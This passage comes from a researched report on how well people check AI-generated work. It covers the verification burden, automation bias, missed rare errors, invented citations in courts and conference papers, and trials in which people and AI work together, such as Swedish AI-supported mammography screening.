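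Patent applications are growing more slowly, or not at all. Wang (2026), in *2025年全球专利申请量创新高 中国大幅领先*, reports the World Intellectual Property Organization's count of 3.9 million applications worldwide in 2025, up 6%. At 6% a year, an office with twice the capacity it needs has almost 12 years before applications exceed that capacity. *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (Digital Science, 2026) reports that applications in the United States fell by 9% in 2025. The 30% growth rate in the worked example therefore fits arXiv much better than patents.

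### The verification burden

For Contaldi's paper, an AI agent retrieved the data, ran the statistics and wrote the draft in about 3.75 hours. Contaldi estimates that this work would normally have taken at least a week. To confirm the results, a referee still has to examine the model, repeat the queries and decide whether the comparison between fields is fair.

In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, Feigh (2026), a cognitive engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, calls the time and mental effort of such checking the verification burden. She argues that checking is a different task from writing and no easier. People remember and understand what they produced better than what they only read, and text that reads smoothly seems more likely to be true.

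Checking also lacks a clear end. The writer of a letter generally knows when it is finished, but a reviewer doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. A reviewer who finds nothing therefore can't tell whether the letter is sound or the search was too short.

Suppose 40 of a hospital's 1,000 letters contain an error, and each reading finds 75% of the errors that remain. At three minutes a letter, a full reading takes 50 hours. The first finds 30 errors, the second finds seven or eight, and the third finds about two. In practice, the later readings would probably find fewer, because a person who overlooks an error once is likely to overlook it again. The hospital has to judge whether the errors another reading would find justify another 50 hours of work.

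When a checker finds an error, the correction needs checking too. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake when the repair took more work. Checking can also be less motivating than writing a page, because an hour of careful checking may only confirm that nothing was wrong.

Scientists describe a similar shift of effort. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, who said AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

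### Time saved and time spent

Despite this burden, several controlled experiments have found a net gain. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) summarises studies in which language models cut writing time and improved quality, helped customer-support staff resolve problems faster, and let programmers complete more tasks. The gains disappear on tasks that do not suit the tools. Timed writing tasks also do not count any time a colleague later spends checking the work.

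In a randomised trial that Feigh cites, experienced software developers instead took 19% longer with AI than without it, although they believed it had made them faster. The trial appeared in July 2025 and coding tools have improved a great deal since, so the 19% figure is weak evidence of present speeds. The developers' mistaken belief is still a reason to be cautious about surveys, which rely on people's own estimates of the time they save.

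In the survey *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), respondents reported saving substantial time, but the correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, practically zero. Some of the saved time could have gone to checking, but it could also have gone to leisure or other tasks. The researchers expect output to rise as workers gain experience with the tools.

Few surveys measure checking AI material separately from creating it. Dynamic Business' *A simple checklist for catching AI slop before it reaches your customers* describes a YouGov poll of more than 1,000 Australian professionals and 200 senior decision-makers, commissioned by the design software company Figma. The professionals said they spent a third of their working time creating or reviewing AI material. Among the decision-makers, 78% said output had risen and 59% said fixing AI output was now one of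 the most time-consuming parts of their job.

Low checking times can also mean that nobody checked. In the same poll, 27% of professionals said their organisation shares AI-generated work without checking it. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it, though this could mean once or every day.

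The recipient may then have to do the work. Scott's *The Workslop Crisis* repeats an estimate by researchers from BetterUp and Stanford that a colleague needs about two hours to fix each piece of poor AI work that looks finished. The article appears on the website of Workday, which sells office software, and the estimate is based on workers' reports. If it is roughly right, a three-minute check by the sender saves time overall whenever it prevents more than one such case in 40 outputs. The sender may still skip the check, because it takes up their time to save a colleague's.

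Deadlines make careful checking less likely. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) studied people using AI at hackathons, short competitions to build software. Under time pressure, participants who preferred to review code in small pieces accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. Some also worked in fields they did not know well enough to judge the code, a problem that more time alone would not have solved.

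### When reviewers get less time

If V × L exceeds C, an institution can let a queue grow, leave some items unread or give each item less time. Patent offices provide evidence of growing queues and of less time per item. Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 applications to the European Patent Office, in which applications filed when the office was busier took longer to examine.

The evidence on shorter reviews comes from a study of American patent examiners by Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, which Naito also cites. Examiners search for earlier inventions that would rule out a patent. Some promotions give them fewer hours for each application. After those promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

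The lower validity of promoted examiners' patents is evidence against the idea that they searched less because experience had made them quicker. Short searches would also lead examiners to grant too many patents, because they need a reason to reject an application and are less likely to find one in a short search. The study covers human-written applications from before generative AI, so it is evidence about hurried reviewers rather than about AI output.

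An overloaded institution may not notice the decline, since it can count only the errors it finds. Suppose reviewers handle a million outputs a year, 1% of which are faulty, and catch 75% of the faults. They record 7,500 errors and miss 2,500. If volume then doubles and the hurried reviewers catch only 35%, they record 7,000 errors, slightly fewer than before, but miss 13,000, about five times as many.

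The strain can also drive away the best reviewers. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, warn that if expert reviewers resign, employers may replace them with junior staff who trust AI output more and approve it faster. Capacity would then appear to increase if measured in items per hour.

### What moderation costs the moderators

Besides taking time and wages, some checking can harm the people who do it. Moderators on social platforms review posts that users or software have flagged, and may see violence and sexual abuse for hours a day. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement covered more than 10,000 current and former moderators.

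In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that a psychiatrist in Nairobi had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts in Kenya. The diagnoses were part of a legal case against Facebook's owner, Meta, and the contractor that employed the moderators. People who join a lawsuit are not a random sample, so the number cannot be used to estimate how common the illness is among moderators.

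Platforms have been moving some of this work to software. In August 2025 TikTok put several hundred British trust and safety jobs at risk as it made more use of AI, and said that automated systems already took down more than 85% of the posts it removed for breaking its rules. Fewer people see the worst material as a result, but the work may get harder for the moderators who remain, because software that clears harmless posts leaves them with a higher proportion of disturbing ones.

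## How well do people catch AI errors?

Most of the cost estimates above assumed that a checker catches 75% of errors. In practice, the share caught varies with what the AI has suggested, how long the person has been watching and how rare the errors are. Psychologists and doctors have measured each effect in experiments, and courts and scientific conferences provide evidence from real work.

### Automation bias

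Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
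|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. That group had only five people. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time in the main set, and a clinic would probably not keep a product that was wrong that often. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but it does not show how often this happens in hospitals.

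When AI drafts a document, the whole draft acts as a suggestion. A doctor who writes a letter has to recall the dose, but one who reviews a finished letter starts from the "50 milligrams" already in it.

### Declining attention

In the Second World War, radar operators watched screens for hours, looking for faint, infrequent signals. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test of this kind of work, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, except for 12 double steps in each half hour. They pressed a key whenever they saw a double step.

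They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 26% in the second. The miss rate then barely changed, reaching 28% in the last half hour. Most of the decline in accuracy came early, which suggests that frequent breaks would help more than a slightly shorter shift.

Mackworth's participants had to follow the pointer as it moved, but a reviewer can take as long as they need to read a letter on a screen. His result therefore applies more directly to supervising an AI agent as it works than to checking documents at one's own pace.

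### Rare errors

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping pictures of other objects, much as an airport screener looks for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is called the low-prevalence effect. After many images without a tool, people decide sooner that there is nothing to find.

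Some of these misses may be mistaken key presses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let participants change their last answer, and the extra misses largely disappeared. They concluded that people had got used to pressing "no" and noticed the target a moment too late. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) repeated the test with more realistic images of luggage. People still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves, so an undo button is worth having but does not solve the problem.

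### Why better systems can be harder to check

If people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, improving an AI system makes each remaining error harder to catch. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 outputs and miss errors at the rates that Wolfe and colleagues found. If 10% of the outputs are faulty, the reviewers miss 160 of the 1,000 errors. If developers cut the error rate to 1%, the reviewers miss 30 of the 100 errors. Each error is then almost twice as likely to be missed, but far fewer are missed in total.

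The number of missed errors rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. If the developers had merely halved the error rate, from 10% to 5%, missed errors would have increased only if the reviewers' miss rate had more than doubled, from 16% to over 32%. With a tenfold cut, missed errors can't increase, because the miss rate would have to exceed 100%.

Growing volume can cancel the benefit of better screening. Naito gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate but receives three times as many applications, so the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

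Reviewers also have less incentive to check carefully as an AI system becomes more accurate. Naito cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that employers must then pay reviewers more to keep them vigilant. If a system errs once in a thousand outputs, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 99.9% of the time, so an employer will struggle to tell that person from a careful one.

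Steady performance can also lead people to check a system less. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants operated a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. The difference disappeared when checking the system was their only task. This matters for hospitals and offices, where checking AI output is rarely anyone's only job.

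### Loss of skill

A reviewer needs enough skill to reach a judgement without the machine, and that skill may fade with disuse. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

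Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true change could be small or very large.

The study cannot show that AI caused the fall in adenoma detection, because it did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the analysis did not capture. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, counting those done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas anyway. All the doctors were experienced, so the result provides little evidence about trainees, who may never acquire the skill.

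### False citations in court

Lawyers ought to be good at catching AI errors. They have a duty to check what they file, an opponent who benefits from exposing their mistakes, and a judge who can punish them. An invented case is also one of the easiest AI errors to detect, because anyone can look it up.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that they stood by the decisions when the court and the other side challenged them. They also supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had written too. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

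Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions. It held 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them American, according to the legal software company Vaquill. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most involve people representing themselves, but that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

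The British pattern is similar. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) attributes 64% of 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the other 18% mixed or unclear. The list includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that it cannot show which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many filings each group prepares with AI.

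Charlotin's count has no denominator either, so it gives no error rate. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. It omits AI-assisted filings with sound citations and false citations that nobody noticed. The 2,184 decisions would amount to about 0.2% of a million AI-assisted filings, or 0.02% of ten million. The rising total could reflect more use of AI, more vigilant courts or worse checking, so it can't show whether sanctions deter anyone.

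Individual cases show more about how checking fails. In April 2026 a senior lawyer at the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a child for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the lawyer's written record referred three times to a 2024 case, *R v J*, which does not exist. She later said she had meant a real case from 2009.

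A Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) prosecutor relied on a nonexistent case when she decided to prosecute a child, and a more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The CPS sent the record to the child's lawyers in October. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) says the lawyers found that the cited case did not exist. The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome. The court did not say how the citation arose, but *The Guardian* reported in November that it understood the source to be an AI answer in an internet search.

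People can miss AI errors even after being warned about them. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes a Nevada lawsuit in which a local lawyer used AI to draft a motion. Lawyers at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, were supposed to double-check his citations. Opposing counsel pointed out that some of the sources did not exist. The plaintiff's lawyers eventually filed a corrected motion, but it still cited one nonexistent case and cited another case for a point it did not address.

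Six of the group's lawyers were on the case at the time. One told the judge that they had not read the brief that listed the errors. The judge ordered the group and the local lawyer's firm to pay the other side's legal fees. This looks more like several people each leaving the check to someone else than like automation bias.

Opposing lawyers caught the errors in both cases. They had not written the documents and wanted to find mistakes. A hospital letter has no such reader. This safeguard can fail even in court. Naito cites an American case in which a trial judge issued an order that relied on invented cases, and an appeal court later overturned it.

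Courts probably also miss subtler errors. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest AI models sometimes conceded points they did not need to, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. The cases in those briefs were real, so looking them up would not have revealed these errors.

### False references in peer review

Several experts review a scientific paper before publication, but checking the reference list is only a small part of their job. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) examined accepted papers from four computer science conferences. It found that in 2025, about one in 20 papers at USENIX Security and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, contained at least two academic references that were likely false.

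The researchers counted a reference only if the work did not exist or the list of authors was substantially wrong. They ignored errors such as a wrong year. A program compared each reference with several databases and searched the web for those it could not match. Russinovich's *RefChecker*, the tool's public description, gives more detail, though the current version of the tool may differ from the one in the study. The program flags a reference if, for example, no database lists it or fewer than 60% of its authors match. A language model then searches for the work and labels the reference "likely", "uncertain" or "unlikely" to be fabricated. Because a program assigns these labels, some references labelled "likely" may be real.

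Such programs can mistake many real references for fakes. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers could not be traced. A corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), found that most of the apparent fakes came from faults in the audit, such as errors in extracting text from PDF files. İlter reread the references from the papers' source files, checked doubtful ones by hand, and counted 13 fabrications among 9,012, or 0.14%. The web search in Russinovich and colleagues' method should remove many such false alarms.

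In a separate analysis, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues used their company's software to scan 4,841 papers and had a person verify each citation they listed. They listed 100 false citations from just over 50 papers, about 1% of those scanned. GPTZero sells the software, so it benefits from alarming results. The 1% does not conflict with the one in 20, because GPTZero says it found hundreds of false citations and listed only some of them.

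According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), three to five experts reviewed each of these papers. Some of the errors were obvious. One reference listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another named John Doe and Jane Smith. The reviewers probably never read these entries, since anyone who did would be unlikely to find them convincing.

NeurIPS had told its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations, according to a statement quoted in *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026). The conference added that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper, since an author may have asked an AI system to format a citation to a real work. That is a fair point about the science, but the missed references show that telling reviewers to look for errors does not ensure that they find them.

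Fake references are harder to catch because they are rare. If every paper had 50 references, and one paper in 20 had two false ones, a reviewer would have to check an average of 500 references to find one fake. Subtler fakes can also pass a quick check. Nine of İlter's 13 fabrications mixed details of real publications with invented ones, and two of those nine had the correct identification number of the work they distorted, so a reviewer who looked up the number would have found a real paper.

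Peer review removes some papers with false references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of language technology conferences, found a lower share of papers with suspected false references among accepted papers than among a set of submissions that their authors had made public. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) analysed 111 million references and estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 false ones. Yin concluded that preprint moderation and journals catch only a fraction of them.

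### Reviews written by AI

Some reviewers hand the reviewing to AI. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) analysed the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI conference. Software from Pangram, which sells AI-text detection, classed 15,899 of them as fully AI-generated.

To test for false accusations, Emi ran the software on ICLR's 2022 reviews. It classed none as fully AI-generated, so it is unlikely that many of the 15,899 were purely human work. Some reviewers may still have formed their own opinions and had AI write them up, a practice the test couldn't assess because the 2022 reviews contained few or no examples of it. Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and argues that reviewers were delegating their judgement as well as their writing. The scores are some evidence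 for this, but reviewers who use AI heavily might be more lenient for other reasons.

ICLR required reviewers to disclose their use of AI and held them responsible for what it wrote. A conference that counts completed reviews would still record a review written with AI as a human check.

### What improves detection

Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other ways of making people think first, such as a delay before the AI's answer appeared. Their 199 participants used an AI system to choose healthier ingredients for meals. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were shown the suggestion with an explanation, but they still accepted some. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so an employer may find them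 hard to keep in use.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer can also lead people to reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who first recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore suits work where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

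Writing your own version before reading the AI's draft is impractical for long documents, since a doctor who had already written the whole letter would not need the AI. But she could note the dose before opening the draft, which takes seconds and guards against errors in the most important detail.

Planting known errors among the items people review makes errors less rare. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, reduced misses when targets became rare again. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

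Suppose a hospital has 1,000 letters, four of which contain a wrong dose. Adding 38 letters with deliberate errors raises the share with errors from 0.4% to about 4% and adds less than 4% to the reading. It also lets the hospital estimate its reviewers' sensitivity, the share of errors they catch, which it otherwise cannot know because it never sees the errors they miss. If the reviewers catch 24 of the 38, their estimated sensitivity is 63%, though with so few tests the true figure could be from about 47% to 77%.

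The estimate is useful only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Reviewers who expect more errors tend to raise more false alarms. The hospital must also make sure that no planted letter reaches a patient.

Training people to catch an automated aid's errors works better when they see it make some. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, taught engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automated diagnostic aid. Some students saw the aid make mistakes during training, while the others only heard that it could. Those who had seen mistakes later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but some students in the experiment still followed a wrong diagnosis.

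More time helps when reviewers miss errors because they are rushed, as with the American patent examiners who searched less after promotions cut their hours per application. It would not have helped the lawyers in Nevada, who had about a month between the last notice of errors and their corrected filing.

Explanations have a poorer record. Naito cites a review that found they have often failed to reduce automation bias. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

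Explanations do help when they make an answer quicker to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes to solve with an AI's advice. When the mazes were hard to solve alone, people accepted fewer wrong answers if the explanations made the advice easy to verify. In the hospital's letter, a link from the dose to the matching line in the doctor's notes would make the dose quicker to check, while a paragraph on why 50 milligrams is suitable would only give the doctor more text to check.

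## When do people and AI together beat either alone?

Reviewers miss errors and also change correct answers, so a reviewer who catches many mistakes can still leave the work worse overall.

Suppose an AI system gives the right answer 90% of the time and a person reviews every answer. Let a be the probability that the reviewer keeps a right answer, and c the probability that the reviewer replaces a wrong answer with the right one. The share of final answers that are right is:

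0.9a + 0.1c

If a is 0.95 and c is 0.40, this comes to 0.855 + 0.04, or 89.5%. The AI system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. The reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 wrong answers but makes 45 of the 900 right ones wrong, which leaves 895. The organisation has paid for 1,000 checks and has five fewer right answers than the AI system gave alone.

### The break-even ratio

Let p be the AI system's accuracy. Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil:

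(1 − p)c > p(1 − a)

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)(1 − a) gives:

c/(1 − a) > p/(1 − p)

The left side is the rate at which the reviewer corrects wrong answers, divided by the rate at which they make right ones wrong. The right side is the number of right answers for every wrong one. At 90% accuracy there are nine, so the break-even ratio is 9. The reviewer in the example has a ratio of 0.40/0.05, or 8. At 99% accuracy the break-even ratio is 99.

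| AI accuracy | Break-even ratio | Share of errors to correct, if the reviewer spoils 5% of right answers | Share of right answers the reviewer can spoil, if they correct 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 12% | 17% |
| 90% | 9 | 45% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | Impossible | 0.4% |

A reviewer who changes 5% of right answers to wrong ones cannot improve a system that is 99% accurate. Even if they corrected all ten errors in 1,000 answers, they would introduce about 50 new ones.

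These rates are related to sensitivity and specificity, but they measure what the reviewer changes rather than what the reviewer flags. In the earlier hospital letters example, the checker flagged 30 wrong doses and 48 sound letters. If the checker changed every flagged dose from memory, they would correct at most 30 letters and spoil up to 48. If they looked up each flagged dose in the doctor's notes first, they would leave the 48 alone, and the false alarms would only take time. A reviewer can therefore improve even a very accurate system if they have something reliable to check against.

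The formula also treats all errors as equally serious. If each error the reviewer corrects is three times as harmful as each one they introduce, the break-even ratio at 90% accuracy falls from 9 to 3, and the reviewer in the example is well worth having.

The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the reviewer's experience. In its main part, the suggested ratings were right 70% of the time, so the break-even ratio was 2.3. The very experienced radiologists had a ratio of 2.6, which implies an overall accuracy of about 71%, one point better than the suggestions alone. The inexperienced ones had a ratio of about 1 and an accuracy of about 62%. The very experienced group had only five people, so its advantage over the suggestions could easily be chance.

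### The 106 experiments

Complementarity means that a person and an AI system perform better together than either does alone. If the person alone is right 93% of the time and the AI system alone 90%, a pair that is right 91% of the time is more accurate than the AI system but less accurate than the person, so it is not complementary.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for complementarity, which they call synergy, in experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how well people alone, the AI system alone and the two together performed, with enough statistics to compare them. They found 106 such experiments, which gave 370 comparisons.

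To combine tests with different scoring, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure called Hedges' g. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of ten points, a g of −0.23 means the pair scored about 2.3 points lower.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks where people chose between fixed options | −0.27 |
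| The same, in tasks where people created something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| The same, where people alone did better than the AI system | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI system did better than people alone | −0.54 |

On average, AI helped people, but the two together did worse than the stronger of them alone. The gain in creative tasks is based on 34 comparisons and could be zero, although the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. The contrast is largest in the last two rows.

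Two tasks from a single study suggest why people and AI together beat either alone in some cases but not others. In both tasks, people used the same kind of display and got AI advice that was right 73% of the time. When they judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the advice, which was worse than the AI system alone. When they identified birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the advice, which was better than either alone. The break-even ratio was 2.7 in both tasks, so the difference must come from how people used the advice. To reach 90% with the birds, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI system's errors, and more if they changed any of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it.

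These results are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the systems were not generative, and in more than 95% of them a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI. The average loss may also have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023.

### What newer studies add

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, combining 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). That loss shrinks to −0.20 without eight unusual experiments, but it remains statistically significant.

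More than 90% of the new comparisons never tested the AI system alone, so they cannot show whether the person added anything to it. The experiments that did test the AI alone may also differ from the rest. And because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, its results apply more to earlier models than to the ones people use now.

AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. A model from a different company rechecked the numbers taken from 30 papers and found no incorrect average, standard deviation or sample size. The researchers' own checks, which they call a sanity check, were also small.

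Trials with doctors mostly fit the pattern. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a later trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. But the trial did not show that doctors with AI did better than AI alone.

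How people and AI work together also seems to matter. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a combined analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed work to the other. Full complementarity, where the two together outperform either alone, was less common than expected.

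### Conversation and fixed advice

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found a clearer gain when people could talk to the AI system. They analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The participants worked first alone and then with one of two language models from 2024.

People working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4o alone answered 71% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered 39%. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, the researchers estimated that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama raised it by 16. People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. People also improved on questions that the AI system could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers.

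The researchers then applied the same method to the experiments by Bansal and colleagues on AI explanations, in which 1,621 people saw an AI system's recommendation but could not reply to it. People with the recommendation did better than people without it only on questions the system got right, and they did worse on every question it got wrong. They achieved only 21–38% of the gain they would have made by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the system's.

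A reviewer who is given a finished letter is in much the same position as the people who saw fixed recommendations. Letting the reviewer question the system, for example by asking where it found the dose, might help. The comparison between the two sets of experiments is only suggestive, because they also differed in their tasks and AI systems. An AI system with 71% accuracy also has a break-even ratio of only 2.4, so the same people might not have improved on a stronger model.

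People's skill at solving problems alone also only partly predicted their skill at working with AI, leaving at least 38% of the variation unexplained. An organisation that picks reviewers only for their expertise may therefore miss some of the best ones, and could learn more by testing candidates on AI output with known errors.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast screening in southern Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support.

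In the study Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists knew the score throughout. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists looked at the images without the marks first. Radiologists made every decision to clear a woman or call her back for more tests.

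The interim analysis of the first 80,033 women shows how well the score sorted the mammograms in the AI group. The table leaves out 306 mammograms that the software could not score.

| Risk score | Mammograms | Radiologists | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

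About 7% of the mammograms contained 85% of the cancers found, and those were the ones that two people read.

Two later papers reported the results for all the women. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted the cancers found and the readings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

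| Measure | Standard double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The false-alarm rate was the same in both groups, about 15 for every 1,000 women without cancer. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but at their assumed speed of 50 mammograms an hour, the reduction in the final results comes to nearly 1,000 hours of reading.

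Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of at most 20%, so the trial showed that AI support was not unacceptably worse, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, only 11 fewer, although screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the number of interval cancers should have fallen much further. Some of the 76 would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. Hernström and colleagues report, somewhat reassuringly, that of the 23 extra cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, about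 half were of the most aggressive grade and none of the increase was in the least aggressive. But as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, or deaths from breast cancer.

Strictly, the trial did not test for complementarity, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. The interim figures still suggest that the radiologists contributed a great deal. Recalling every woman whom the software scored 10 would have brought back 2,875 women and found 208 of the 244 cancers. The radiologists recalled 861 women and found all 244. But the software alone might have caught some cancers that the radiologists wrongly dismissed, and a newer version might do better.

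### Why this division of labour worked

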